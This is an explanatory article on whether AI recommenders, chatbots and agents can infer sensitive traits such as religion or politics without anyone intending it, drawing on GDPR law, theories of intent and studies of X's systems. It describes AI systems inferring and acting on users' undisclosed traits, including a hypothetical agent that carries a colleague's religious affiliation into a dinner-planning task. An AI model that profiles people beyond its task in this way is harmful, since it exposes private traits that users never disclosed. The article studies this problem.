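# Whether AI systems can profile people and violate their privacy without anyone intending it

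## What profiling is and how an AI system can learn about a person

Profiling is the automated use of data about a person to evaluate or predict something about them, such as their health, politics or behaviour. Lenders do it to estimate who will repay, and advertisers do it to sort people by likely interest. In both cases somebody chose the trait and built a system to find it. But an AI system that learns from large records of behaviour to do some other job may infer and act on a sensitive trait that nobody told it to work out. The question is whether this can happen through ordinary optimisation or a fault, or whether it always takes intent or careful design. The same question applies to manipulation, which a profile makes easier.

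Engineers build a hypothetical music service only to keep people listening. It has no field for religion, and they have never discussed the subject. After a year, its software has adjusted to a group of users who don't listen on Sunday mornings, play choral music before Easter and skip songs with swearing. Two people who like the same band now get different suggestions, and the difference correlates with whether they go to church, but nobody at the company knows this because nobody has checked.

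### The legal definition

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines profiling in Article 4(4) as "any form of automated processing of ..." that uses the data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". Its examples include analysing or predicting someone's health, economic situation, interests, reliability and movements. The words "in particular" introduce the examples, so the list is open and can include aspects it does not name, such as religion and politics. Britain kept the definition after leaving the EU, and the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) still had the same wording in July 2026.

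The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the EU's data protection advisory body at the time, split the definition of profiling into three elements. One is that the processing must be at least partly automated, so a bank employee who weighs a credit score before granting a mortgage is still using a profile.

The processing also has to involve personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An online identifier can make someone identifiable without a name, so a listening history filed under an account number would normally qualify. This definition is under negotiation. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, with talks on the wider reform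 still ahead.

The remaining element, evaluation, makes the music service a hard case. According to the Working Party's guidelines, "the objective of the profiling must be to evaluate personal aspects" of someone. A shop that sorts customers by age or gender for an overall count, and draws no conclusion about any individual, is therefore not profiling them. But the word "objective" comes from the guidelines, not from Article 4(4), which has only "the use of personal data to evaluate". That "to" could describe either the purpose of the processing or what it does.

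The music service profiles its listeners' musical taste on either reading, because predicting what someone will enjoy is predicting a personal preference. Their religion is another matter. If profiling needs a purpose, the service has not profiled religion, whereas if the effect is enough, it may have. (Purposes also come in degrees, from an explicit instruction down to a side effect that a company knows about and leaves alone.)

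### Collection, leaks and personalisation

In the account the Working Party borrowed from the Council of Europe, profiling has three stages: someone gathers data, software searches the data for correlations, and the software applies a correlation to an individual. The music service had data from its first day, in the form of play counts. The later stages add an inferred attribute, a trait the system works out about a person who did not state it, and the guidelines treat this as "new" personal data. Privacy International's *Data Is Power* points out that seemingly uninteresting data can reveal highly sensitive details, and that the resulting profile may be wrong. A company that collects only dull facts therefore cannot rule out producing a sensitive profile.

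For two decades advertisers relied on cookies, search queries and click records to guess who people were. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) argues that a conversational AI system can build a demographic profile without this tracking, because a user's routine prompts contain enough information.

A leak is different because it exposes information that already exists. The GDPR's term is a personal data breach, a security failure that leads to loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure, among other things. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security and privacy study, makes a similar distinction for language models. It separates data extraction, which recovers text a model memorised in training, from attribute inference, which targets properties that a person never disclosed. A chatbot leaks information if it recites a stranger's phone number, but not if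 it works out a user's age from their slang, though that inference may still violate the user's privacy.

Personalisation means changing what a system shows or says according to who the user is taken to be. It can happen without any inference, as when someone sets an app to Polish and gets Polish menus. A profile can also be stored in a database without being used to personalise anything.

Implicit personalisation combines the two, because the model tailors its output to traits it guesses from indirect cues without being told to guess. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) gives an example with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When asked for ten fashion products that a 25-year-old trader at the firm Citadel would like, the model included a men's watch. When asked for autobiographies, it made choices that the researchers interpreted as a guess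 at political affiliation from gender, age and location. The first request did not mention gender, and the second did not mention political affiliation. These are illustrations, and the guesses can be inferred only from the products the model chose. It may have linked "trader" to men's watches without representing the customer's gender in any further way.

### Recovering a trait from weak cues

Profiling depends on correlated behaviour. If people who share a trait also tend to do certain other things, those things carry information about the trait. *Consuming Values* (2026), a study of consumers' social views, gives an example of deliberate profiling. The researchers sorted cardholders into two camps based on the views their donations revealed, then trained a model on 70 percent of those donors' cards and held back the rest. The inputs were demographics and whether the person had ever bought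 anything at each of 1,000 merchants, but not the donations. Shopping at any one merchant is weak evidence of a person's politics, but a model can combine many such facts into a stronger prediction. The researchers could then apply the model to people who had never donated and estimate which camp each was closer to.

As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the music service's listeners go to church. Before considering any behaviour, the odds that a given listener goes to church are 1 to 1. Suppose also that each of the three cues (quiet Sundays, choral music before Easter, skipping songs with swearing) appears in 40% of churchgoers and 20% of other listeners. Dividing 40 by 20 gives each cue a likelihood ratio of 2, so each cue that appears multiplies the odds by 2.

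| Cues observed | Odds of being a churchgoer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet checked | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Two | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three | 8 to 1 | 89% |

Counting people gives the same answer. Among 500 listeners who go to church, 40% of 40% of 40%, or 32 people, show all three cues. Among 500 listeners who don't, 20% of 20% of 20%, or 4 people, do. So 32 of the 36 listeners who show all three cues go to church, or about 89%. The other 4 get the wrong label, and the cues are less clear for the remaining 964 listeners.

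This estimate depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the cues are independent within each group. If the churchgoers who play choral music are mostly the same ones who skip the swearing, the second cue adds less than a full doubling, and three cues that always occur together count as only one, which leaves the estimate at 67%. The second is the starting point, since rarer traits need more evidence. If only 10% of listeners go to church, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and the same three cues bring them to 8 to 9, or 47%.

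Text contains many such cues. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) trained fairly simple classifiers on Reddit comments by people whose gender, country of origin or personality type was on record. The classifiers often beat a naive guess, though results varied considerably by forum and trait. Large language models can make such inferences without a purpose-built classifier. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026), a study of anonymisation, prompted a model to infer an author's attributes from meaning, context and style. But in both studies, as in the one on card purchases, researchers chose which traits to infer. These studies are evidence that the data contain the information, but they leave open whether a system would infer it without being asked.

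### Embeddings and directions

An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a user, a word or an item. Real systems use long lists, but two numbers are enough for an example. A music service might represent the listener Ana as (1, 2) and Ben as (2, −1), and a hymn recording as (1, 1) and a club track as (1, −1). To score a match, the service multiplies the two first numbers, multiplies the two second numbers, and adds the results, which is called taking the inner product. Ana scores 3 with the hymn and −1 with the club track, while Ben scores 1 with the hymn and 3 with the club track, so the service gives Ana the hymn and Ben the club track.

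Those numbers come from training rather than from an engineer. Training typically starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them over many examples until pairs that occurred in the data (Ana played the hymn) score high and pairs that did not occur score low. People who behave alike, for whatever reason, tend to end up with similar numbers.

A direction is a line through the space of embeddings along which one trait varies, and it can combine several numbers on the list. In the example it might be the second number minus the first, which puts Ana at 1 and Ben at −3. To find the direction, an investigator needs outside information, such as a survey in which some listeners stated their religion, and then searches for the combination of numbers that best orders those listeners by their answers. The recommender works without a survey, because the trait affects the inner products it computes whenever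 recordings also differ along that line. In the example, the hymn is at 0 and the club track is at −2.

*Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) describes a real example from the social network X. According to the paper, X's published design represents each user as 256 numbers and ranks possible recommendations by inner products. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reconstructed an approximation of those numbers from recommendations that volunteers had received, and found a direction that closely followed users' left-right politics.

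### Reward and agents

Developers also train models on feedback. A person or another program gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Suppose a cooking chatbot gets a reward of 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and half its users keep a religious diet. Those users approve of a suitable recipe 90% of the time and an ordinary one 50% of the time, and the figures are reversed for everyone else. Giving everybody the same kind of recipe earns an average reward of 0.70. If the model can guess a user's group from their wording and is right 80% of the time, matching the recipe to the guess raises the average to 0.82. Because the two groups prefer different recipes, training pushes the model to respond to signs of religion, even though the developers asked only for approval and never mentioned religion.

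An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as searching or publishing, with little step-by-step human direction. The model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until the task is done. An agent asked to plan a welcome dinner for a new colleague may search the colleague's name for food preferences, open a parish newsletter that lists them as a volunteer, and carry that fact into its next step, even though the user only wanted a restaurant. Unlike the music service, the agent fetches new data as it goes, so no one can list beforehand what it will have read. It may also keep what it finds. *Hidden Risks of Jev* reviews a study that recovered private information from an agent's memory just by sending it queries, and another on how skills an agent has learned can retain sensitive details from past interactions.

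### The two positions

Some researchers argue that this kind of profiling can arise without anyone intending it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that a recommender on X may encode users' political leanings without anyone having designed it to and without the platform knowing. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) reach a similar view in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, based on a model they trained on what nearly 40,000 X users had shared.

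One sound case would establish that an AI system can profile people without anyone intending it. The case would have to show that the system encodes the trait itself rather than something correlated with it, such as age, that the trait affects what the system does or records, and that nobody specified it. The last condition is difficult to establish from outside a company, as *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) illustrates. It found that a component built on Grok, X's AI model, can label every post's political inclination, with values that include left, right and neutral, and that the code counts the labelled posts each viewer sees. The released code supports the claim that the label does not affect ranking, but it does not show where the counts go. The label applies to posts, but somebody defined it, so using it to profile people would be active profiling. Passive profiling is a by-product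 of pursuing another objective. One platform can contain both, so an outsider who detects political sorting still has to work out where it came from.

The opposing view is that profiling needs intent or careful design. Its supporters can point to the deliberate work in *Consuming Values*, where researchers chose the trait, found people who had revealed it and set data aside for checking. They can add that a direction in an embedding means nothing to anyone until an investigator identifies it with survey data. But their claim covers all cases, so they would have to show that whenever a system acts on a sensitive trait, it does so because someone decided to look for that trait, or that what arises without such a decision is too crude to count as a profile. The Working Party's reference to an "objective" cannot settle this, because defining profiling as purposeful evaluation rules out unintended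 profiling without changing the fact that the music service gives churchgoers different songs.

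## What it means for profiling to be unintended

The engineers at the hypothetical music service did not set out to learn who goes to church. They might still have guessed that their software would infer this and launched it anyway, or they might never have considered the possibility. "Nobody intended it" could describe both cases, although in the first the engineers foresaw the profiling.

### Five cases

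Criminal lawyers have long needed finer distinctions of intent, because the same killing can be murder or manslaughter depending on what the killer had in mind. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) adapts their categories to software. Profiling is often not a crime, but the categories also apply to people who build systems that profile.

| The profile is | The builder | At the music service | Nearest legal term |
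|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at | Wants the profile | The company sells a list of likely churchgoers | Direct intent |
| Needed | Wants something that cannot work without it | The company promises songs that churchgoers and others both like | Direct intent, as a means |
| Foreseen | Expects it as a side effect | Engineers know that song choice tracks religion and launch anyway | Oblique intent, or recklessness |
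| Overlooked | Could have foreseen it but did not look | Nobody checks | Negligence |
| Unforeseeable | Could not reasonably have foreseen it | Skipped songs turn out to track an illness that no one had linked to music | None |

A profile needed to reach a goal counts as directly intended, though this may seem harsh. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court held that he intended to corrupt a public official because his plan depended on the bribe.

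Oblique intent covers side effects. Someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money may not want the passengers dead, but knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off. Similarly, an engineer who is nearly certain that a recommender will sort people by religion obliquely intends that profiling. An engineer who sees only a substantial risk and ignores it without good reason is reckless.

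When a builder overlooks the fact that a system is profiling people, the builder's blame depends on what they should have known. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describe a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe for a heart patient because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read them. Avoiding the facts on purpose is worse, and courts have sometimes treated such wilful blindness as knowledge.

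What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. Researchers have published evidence that a recommender on X encodes users' politics, so another social network would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the same result in its own system.

Design intent means that the people who build or run a system aim for it to do the thing in question. It covers only profiles that are aimed at or needed. The other three kinds, foreseen, overlooked and unforeseeable profiles, can all arise without anyone wanting them. A lawyer might object that a foreseen profile is obliquely intended, so overlooked and unforeseeable profiles are better evidence that profiling can happen by accident.

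### Objective, inference, use and harm

A builder can intend one part of a process and not another. The music company's objective is to keep people listening. Its software infers a listener's religion and uses it to choose hymns, and harm follows if a flatmate sees the suggestions and draws conclusions. The company may have overlooked the inference, its use and the harm.

A hospital may deliberately predict which patients will miss appointments and use the predictions, perhaps to double-book those patients' slots. If those patients then wait longer than everyone else, the hospital may have foreseen that harm without wanting it. Evidence that nobody intended harm therefore doesn't show that the profiling was unintended.

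### Advertising on X

*Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) uses X as an example to place four kinds of system on a continuum from active to passive profiling. Advertising is at the active end, followed by Community Notes (X's crowdsourced fact-checking), recommenders and chatbots.

X let advertisers choose who would not see an ad. *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (Bouchaud, 2025) examined the public repository of ads that EU law requires X to keep. The French energy company TotalEnergies ran 86 ads with 432 excluded terms, including the names of Green politicians and "Kosher". Dell's French account excluded "#lesbienne". The European Commission's home affairs department excluded terms including "Christian", "Marine Le Pen" and "Nazi". In December 2024, the EU's data protection supervisor found that the Commission had illegally targeted people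 using data on their political views.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti treat this as the clearest case of active profiling and describe the labels as X's own. According to Bouchaud's earlier report, however, advertisers could type in the excluded keywords themselves. X then withheld the ad from anyone who had posted the word or interacted with a post containing it, so nobody at X had to decide that people who mention kosher food are Jewish.

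X did write the labels for a separate feature, a menu of more than 10,000 conversation topics that included "Political affiliation - Rassemblement National", Marine Le Pen's party. Another option let advertisers find people whose interests resembled those of an account's followers. EDF, the French electricity company, used this option with the accounts of Greta Thunberg and the French Green party. EDF chose the political accounts, and X's software worked out who was similar to their followers.

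An advertiser's reason for excluding people can be unclear. Babbel, which sells language lessons, excluded a list made up largely of insults, along with the word "Trans" and the name of the politician Éric Zemmour. It may only have wanted to keep its ads away from abusive posts, but the setting excluded people. Nine organisations that complained to the European Commission considered such targeting incompatible with the EU's Digital Services Act "regardless of intent", according to Agence Europe's *Nine civil society organisations urge European Commission to open a new investigation*.

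Bouchaud and Ramaciotti think X could easily fix this by deleting the sensitive labels. That would end the active profiling, but perhaps not the passive profiling. The Australian consumer group CHOICE reports in *The ads you see reveal a lot about you* that the algorithms behind online ads still encode traits that platforms bar advertisers from using.

### Community Notes

Community Notes lets volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's work. X displays a correction only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, so the software has to work out who usually disagrees. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out the formula, which in words is:

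predicted rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software counts a "helpful" rating as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, then searches for the numbers that best fit all the ratings. Suppose the general average is 0.5, and two equally lenient raters have viewpoints of +0.8 and −0.8. If only the first rater finds a note helpful, a note viewpoint of 0.625 fits both ratings while the note's helpfulness stays at 0, because 0.8 × 0.625 adds 0.5 to the prediction for the first rater and subtracts 0.5 from the prediction for the second.

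If both raters find a note helpful, viewpoint can't explain it, since whatever raises one prediction lowers the other. The note's helpfulness has to rise to 0.5 instead, which clears the 0.40 needed for display. (This leaves out a penalty on large numbers. The penalty is five times lighter for viewpoints than for leniency and helpfulness, so the fit favours viewpoint as an explanation.)

Without the viewpoint numbers, a partisan note that happened to attract friendly raters would look as good as one with broad support. Telling the two apart therefore requires the profile, whatever anyone at X thinks about profiling.

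Nobody at X entered "left" or "right" as labels for the Community Notes scale. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the scale with independent estimates of users' politics in 13 countries and found that it still followed the main political divide in each. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on Democrats' posts fell on the other. In Japan and Brazil, the scale also tracked attitudes towards elites.

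In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model on 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of disagreement that a single scale misses. X's engineers needed to capture whatever divides raters, and much of that turned out to be politics. This was easy to foresee in the United States, where they had developed the system.

Other people can also find new uses for a profile that a system needs for its task. To choose notes, X calculated a number for each rater's viewpoint. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) used these numbers to label raters below −0.15 as left and those above 0.15 as right, then compared how each group rated notes written by AI.

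### Chatbots and the Grok persona

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti place recommenders that learn users' politics from their behaviour, and chatbots that guess gender or ethnicity from conversational cues, at the passive end. They contrast these with a "romance" persona of xAI's chatbot Grok, which is reportedly instructed to determine the user's sexual orientation. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes how Grok's website revealed the prompts for several personas, and OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025) dates the leak to August 2025.

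In Prompt Master's *xAI Grok System Prompts*, an unofficial reprint, the instructions tell a persona called Companion to ask about the user's orientation "in a natural way". If the reprint is accurate, the persona asks for the trait instead of inferring it, and a user who answers has disclosed it. The profiling would still be intended, because somebody wrote the trait into the instructions.

The same reprint includes a "Loyal Friend" persona with the instruction "don't assume your friend's gender". If the line is genuine, someone at xAI probably expected the model to guess users' genders unless told not to, even though nobody had requested such guesses.

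The continuum ranks systems by how explicitly someone specified the trait, not by how much the builders knew. A recommender's profiling is still passive even if all its engineers are certain that it encodes users' politics.

### Whose intent counts

Several parties can contribute to one profile. X's engineers built a general keyword tool, X's advertising policy banned its use for sensitive categories, and some advertisers appear to have used it that way anyway. The advertisers may not have chosen the keywords themselves. Bouchaud found that Nintendo, Paramount+, LVMH and others used very similar lists, and suggested they may have shared an agency. A manager at Nintendo may never have noticed that the company's list included LFI, a French left-wing party.

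Profiling is unintended only if nobody involved intended it. An investigator therefore has to consider the designers, their employer and the operator, who configures or deploys the finished system. A developer with no interest in anyone's sexuality might train a chatbot, and an operator could then instruct it in one sentence to work out users' sexuality.

The time at which intent is assessed also matters. Ashton discusses *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades made by software. The Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had in mind when writing the program, since a deterministic program gives the same output for the same input. This approach works less well for a system that learns its behaviour after it is written, and one commentator Ashton cites suggests treating such a system more like an agent acting for its programmer.

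An AI system may have intentions of its own. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe a system as having intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They add that describing a system this way implies nothing about its moral status and does not excuse its designers.

### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

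For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends an action if three conditions hold:

- It performs the action.
- It had at least one alternative.
- By its own beliefs, the action has at least as high an expected utility (the value of the possible results, weighted by their probability) as every alternative.

An agent acts to affect an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed to be the same whatever the agent did, some alternative would be at least as good as the action taken. The alternatives come from a reference set, which might include doing nothing. The outcome can be one of several that the agent wants together, provided none of them is superfluous. To intend a particular result, the agent must also think it possible and expect no other possible result to be better.

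Suppose the music service plays Ana a hymn because it predicts that she will listen longer than she would if it played a club track. It could have played the club track but chose the action with the higher predicted value, so it intends to play the hymn. If a long session were guaranteed whichever track it played, the club track would be just as good, so it also intends the long session. But if it were instead guaranteed that Ana's suggestions would reveal her religion, the service would still choose the hymn, because only listening time has value for it. By this definition, then, it does not intend to reveal her religion.

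The profile inside the embeddings is harder to classify, because it helps to produce good matches. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before it can kill five others. The person intended the collision but not the man's death if the analysis treats the two as separate variables, but intended the death if it uses one variable for both.

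We can treat the training procedure as an agent that chooses embeddings. It intends to capture only the listeners' habits if "these listeners share habits" and "these listeners are religious" are separate variables, but it also intends to capture religion if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the choice of model, so their definition can't determine whether training intends to capture religion until someone chooses which variables describe the listeners.

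### Ashton's definition

Ashton's definition of direct intent has four conditions. The table applies them to the recommender and to the company that runs it, to test whether either directly intended listeners' religion to be encoded.

| Condition | Recommender | Company before anyone checks | Company after finding the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It can observe or infer the result | Doubtful, as it has no data on religion | Yes, with a survey | Yes |
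| By its own estimate, its action can cause the result | No, it predicts only listening | No, unless someone suspects | Yes |
| It wants the result, or by its own estimate an alternative is less likely to cause it | No | No | Yes, if it knows how to remove the profile |

Taken literally, the second half of the last condition would make almost any known and avoidable side effect a direct aim, although Ashton keeps side effects in a separate category. He includes the broad wording for situations where the aim is unclear, and defends it because it reflects how courts infer intent from conduct.

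Ashton's definition of oblique intent fits the company better. It requires the agent to intend some other result and to believe that the side effect is almost certain to follow from the action, or from the action and that result together. His definition of means-end intent requires an intermediate result that the agent's action causes and that is necessary for its goal, as the raters' viewpoints are for Community Notes.

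Researchers disagree about whether side effects are intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count them as unintended, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also does so in its later definition of intention for AI agents. Even on Ashton's view, the recommender has no oblique intent, because it makes no prediction about religion.

Both definitions are hard to test on real systems. Carroll and colleagues point out that some of the conditions depend on the system's utility function and its model of the world, which is usually implicit in a language model. They distinguish intent from incentive, which exists when a behaviour increases the reward in training. The music service has an incentive to track religion whenever doing so improves its matches, even if it doesn't intend to.

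### A profile that the company finds and keeps

Suppose an engineer at the music service finally runs a survey, finds a direction in the embeddings that ranks listeners by how often they go to church, and tells the managers, who discuss it and change nothing.

The original profile is still unintended, because under Ashton's rule intent must exist at the time of the act. Later knowledge cannot change what the engineers meant when they trained the system. But the service produces new recommendations every day, and after the meeting the managers know about the profile. From then on the profile is foreseen, even though the code has not changed.

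When managers of a listening service know about a profile and keep it, the profile may be more than a foreseen side effect, depending on why they keep it. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, it remains a side effect if they would leave it alone even if it made no difference to listening, perhaps because nobody has time to remove it. If they keep it because a trial without it lost listeners, they are relying on it as a means. If they start selling the list to churches, they are aiming at it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that they removed the political direction from their reconstruction of X's recommender without making its suggestions less relevant, so a company can't assume that it needs such a profile.

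Blame does not always depend on intent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame by how much more likely an action makes the bad outcome than an alternative would, then reduce the figure if the alternative is costly. Suppose leaving the system alone makes the profile certain, while trying to remove the profile fails 10% of the time. The difference in probability is 0.9. If removal costs 2 more units than doing nothing, on a scale where 10 would excuse the company completely, the degree of blame is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If it costs 9 more units, the degree of blame drops to 0.09.

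Before the survey, the managers thought the chance of a profile was zero whatever they did, so they deserve no blame if judged by their own beliefs. But if they should have known about the risk, blame is calculated from the probabilities they should have assigned, and their degree of blame can be 0.72 even before the survey. Discovering the profile then changes what they intend but doesn't make them more blameworthy.

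Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that once tools can identify which internal variables correspond to politics, a claim of ignorance becomes "untenable". They also worry that if the law ignored passive profiling, a company could find such a variable, exploit it and still say it had never actively profiled anyone. Under the five cases, that excuse fails because a company that deliberately uses the variable is using the profile as at least a means.

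A company might decide never to check whether its system profiles people. It could cite privacy law, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the direction using political positions inferred for large numbers of users, which they think a platform could hardly do without breaking the GDPR. Their proposed remedy avoids inferring users' politics by training a model so that it cannot predict the leanings of public politicians and parties. A company could also use those public accounts to check for a profile. A music service could try something similar with the official accounts of churches and choirs, so it would have trouble arguing that it had no lawful way to check.

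## Recommender systems that learn users' political views

People with similar political views tend to follow the same accounts and share the same articles. A recommender that predicts follows or shares can therefore make fewer errors by placing these people close together in its embedding, even if its engineers never gave it political data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found evidence of this in X's "Who to Follow" suggestions, and Faverjon and colleagues reproduced it in a recommender they trained themselves.

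### Why predicting behaviour encodes politics

Some recommenders rely on descriptions that people wrote, such as a film's genre or a customer's age. Others use only past behaviour, an approach called collaborative filtering. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explains a common version, which learns embeddings by reducing the gap between predicted and real ratings.

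Suppose half the users of a social network are left-wing and half are right-wing, and so are the accounts they can follow. Each user follows 80% of the accounts on their own side and 20% of those on the other. A recommender system predicts whether each user follows each account, where 1 means a follow and 0 means none. If the system has no number that differs between the sides, its best prediction is 0.5 for every pair, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If it has such a number, it can predict 0.8 for pairs on the same side and 0.2 for the rest, which lowers the error to 0.16.

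Training can find that number without a label for it. Suppose Clara follows a hunting federation and Denis doesn't, and that both users and the federation start with the number 0.1. The system predicts 0.5 plus the product of the user's number and the account's number, which is 0.51 for both users. The correct value is 1 for a follow and 0 otherwise, so the error is 0.49 for Clara and −0.51 for Denis. Under the rule that Koren and colleagues describe, each user's number changes by the error times the account's number, so Clara's rises to 0.149 and Denis's falls to 0.049. (This example uses a step size of 1, keeps the federation's number fixed and leaves out a penalty on large numbers.) After many such steps, people who follow similar accounts end up with similar numbers. If accounts about hunting, tax cuts and immigration attract the same followers, one number can help to predict all three,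 and it will track left-right politics.

*On the Mechanisms of Collaborative Learning in VAE Recommenders* (2025) analysed a related type of recommender mathematically and found that training on one user's behaviour improves recommendations for another only if the two users are near each other in the embedding.

Politics is one of many things a recommender system could learn in training. When Koren and colleagues applied their method to Netflix ratings, the leading axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for men or teenagers to serious films with strong female leads. *GenZ* (2025), which also used Netflix data, found that the embeddings reflected particular actors, awards and narrow ranges of release dates more than plots, and concluded that they captured cultural cohorts among the viewers.

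Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that any model optimised for engagement will capture political opinion. This claim is stronger than the mechanism supports, because political views have to affect the behaviour in the data and improve predictions enough to justify using some of the embedding's limited space. Both conditions are likely to hold for follows on X, but perhaps not for reviews of kitchen appliances.

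### Reconstructing X's recommender

Twitter's engineers published the design of their embedding before the company became X. El-Kishky, Markovich and colleagues (2022), in *TwHIN*, describe a network of more than a billion users, posts, adverts and other items, with over 100 billion links such as follows and clicks. The system scores a possible follow like this:

score = (user + relation) · account

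Each term is an embedding, and the dot is an inner product. The relation is the type of link, here "follows". It is the same for everyone, so it can raise or lower an account's score for all users, but differences between users come from the match between user and account. The training objective, which makes no reference to politics, is to score real links above false ones made by swapping in other users or accounts.

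The engineers expected the embedding to be useful beyond predicting links. They wanted a general representation because they did not know all its future uses, and they added it to ad ranking, where it helped cut the cost per conversion by 10.3%. In an experiment, it also improved the detection of offensive tweets in one of two collections, although it had not been trained on data from that task. They list "stance detection at Twitter", or working out someone's position on an issue, among the existing uses of user embeddings. As far as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti know, nobody at X made political profiling an objective. But a company whose engineers wrote this in 2022 could hardly call such a profile unforeseeable, so X's case is better evidence that profiling can happen without being a design goal than that it can happen unforeseeably.

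The finished embedding is private, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had to estimate it from outside. They recruited volunteers in France to install a browser plug-in that recorded the accounts X suggested to them. Between January 2023 and May 2024, it collected 2,549,008 recommendations shown to 682 people. The researchers kept the accounts that X had recommended to at least two volunteers, which gave them 26,509 users, including the volunteers. They also collected data on who followed whom.

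They then searched for the 256 numbers per user that best reproduced the recommendations and follows under Twitter's published formula. The best mix gave 62.6% of the weight to the recommendations and the rest to the follows. They tested the result on a tenth of the data, which they had held back. Given an account that X had recommended and a friend of a friend that it had not, the reconstruction scored the recommended account higher 70% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and simple rules, such as picking the friend of a friend with the most followers, did worse than guessing. The reconstruction therefore captures part of how X chose its suggestions.

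### Finding the political direction

An existing dataset included left-right positions for 8,249 of the 26,509 users. Its creators had estimated each position from the members of parliament the user followed, then calibrated the scale using political scientists' survey ratings of the parties.

To read a trait from an embedding, an investigator projects each user onto a direction. If **x** is the user's list of numbers and **w** is a direction of length 1, the projection is the inner product:

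p = **x** · **w**

Suppose **w** = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and higher projections mean further right. If Clara is at (2, 1), her projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If Denis is at (−0.4, −2.2), his is −0.24 − 1.76 = −2. The projections put Clara on the right and Denis on the left.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for the vector **w** whose projections correlated most strongly with the known political positions. They reached a correlation of 0.887, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A search that can combine 256 numbers will find some correlation even in noise, so they shuffled the political positions among the users 10,000 times and repeated the search each time. Only about 1% of the shuffled versions gave a correlation above 0.194.

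The direction might still have reflected something other than politics, such as age. The researchers estimated users' age and gender with software that analyses profile photos, names and biographies, and their interest in news from their last 200 posts. They found a separate direction for each trait, with a correlation of 0.848 for interest in news, 0.562 for age and 0.384 for gender. None of these directions aligned significantly with the political one. Users' positions along the political direction had a correlation of only 0.172 with their positions along the age direction and −0.275 with those along the gender direction.

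The overlap with popularity was larger, at 0.404. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) found that some features in film data that looked like tastes only tracked how much people watched. The researchers discovered this by comparing users who had watched similar amounts. A stricter test on X would similarly compare left-wing and right-wing accounts with similar numbers of followers.

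Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also checked the direction against which members of parliament people followed. People who followed members of the left-wing La France Insoumise fell to the left of those who followed members of the centrist Renaissance, who fell to the left of those who followed members of the right-wing Rassemblement National. This check is less independent than it looks, because the political positions came from follows of members of parliament and the reconstruction had learned partly from follows. In a better check, the words and hashtags in posts by accounts at the two ends of the direction also matched those accounts' apparent politics.

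The same overlap affects the 0.887 figure. Follows are a legitimate input because X's recommender also learns from them, and politics could enter its embedding in the same way. But some of the political order in the reconstruction may come from the follow data the researchers supplied rather than from the recommendations they observed.

### A recommender trained on shared links

Faverjon and colleagues avoided this overlap by training their recommender only on link sharing. They counted how often each of nearly 40,000 French Twitter users had shared links to each of 426,014 websites, across 23.5 million posts. The users' political positions again came from the accounts they followed.

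The model used matrix factorisation to represent each user and each website with 12 numbers, the size that gave the best accuracy. On data held back from training, it scored 0.35 on a measure of how many of its top ten suggestions were correct. Random guessing would score about 0.0001.

Two of the 12 numbers correlated with users' politics, one being higher for left-wing users and the other for right-wing users. There were probably two because the method allows no negative numbers, so a single left-right number could not lower a left-wing user's score for a right-wing website.

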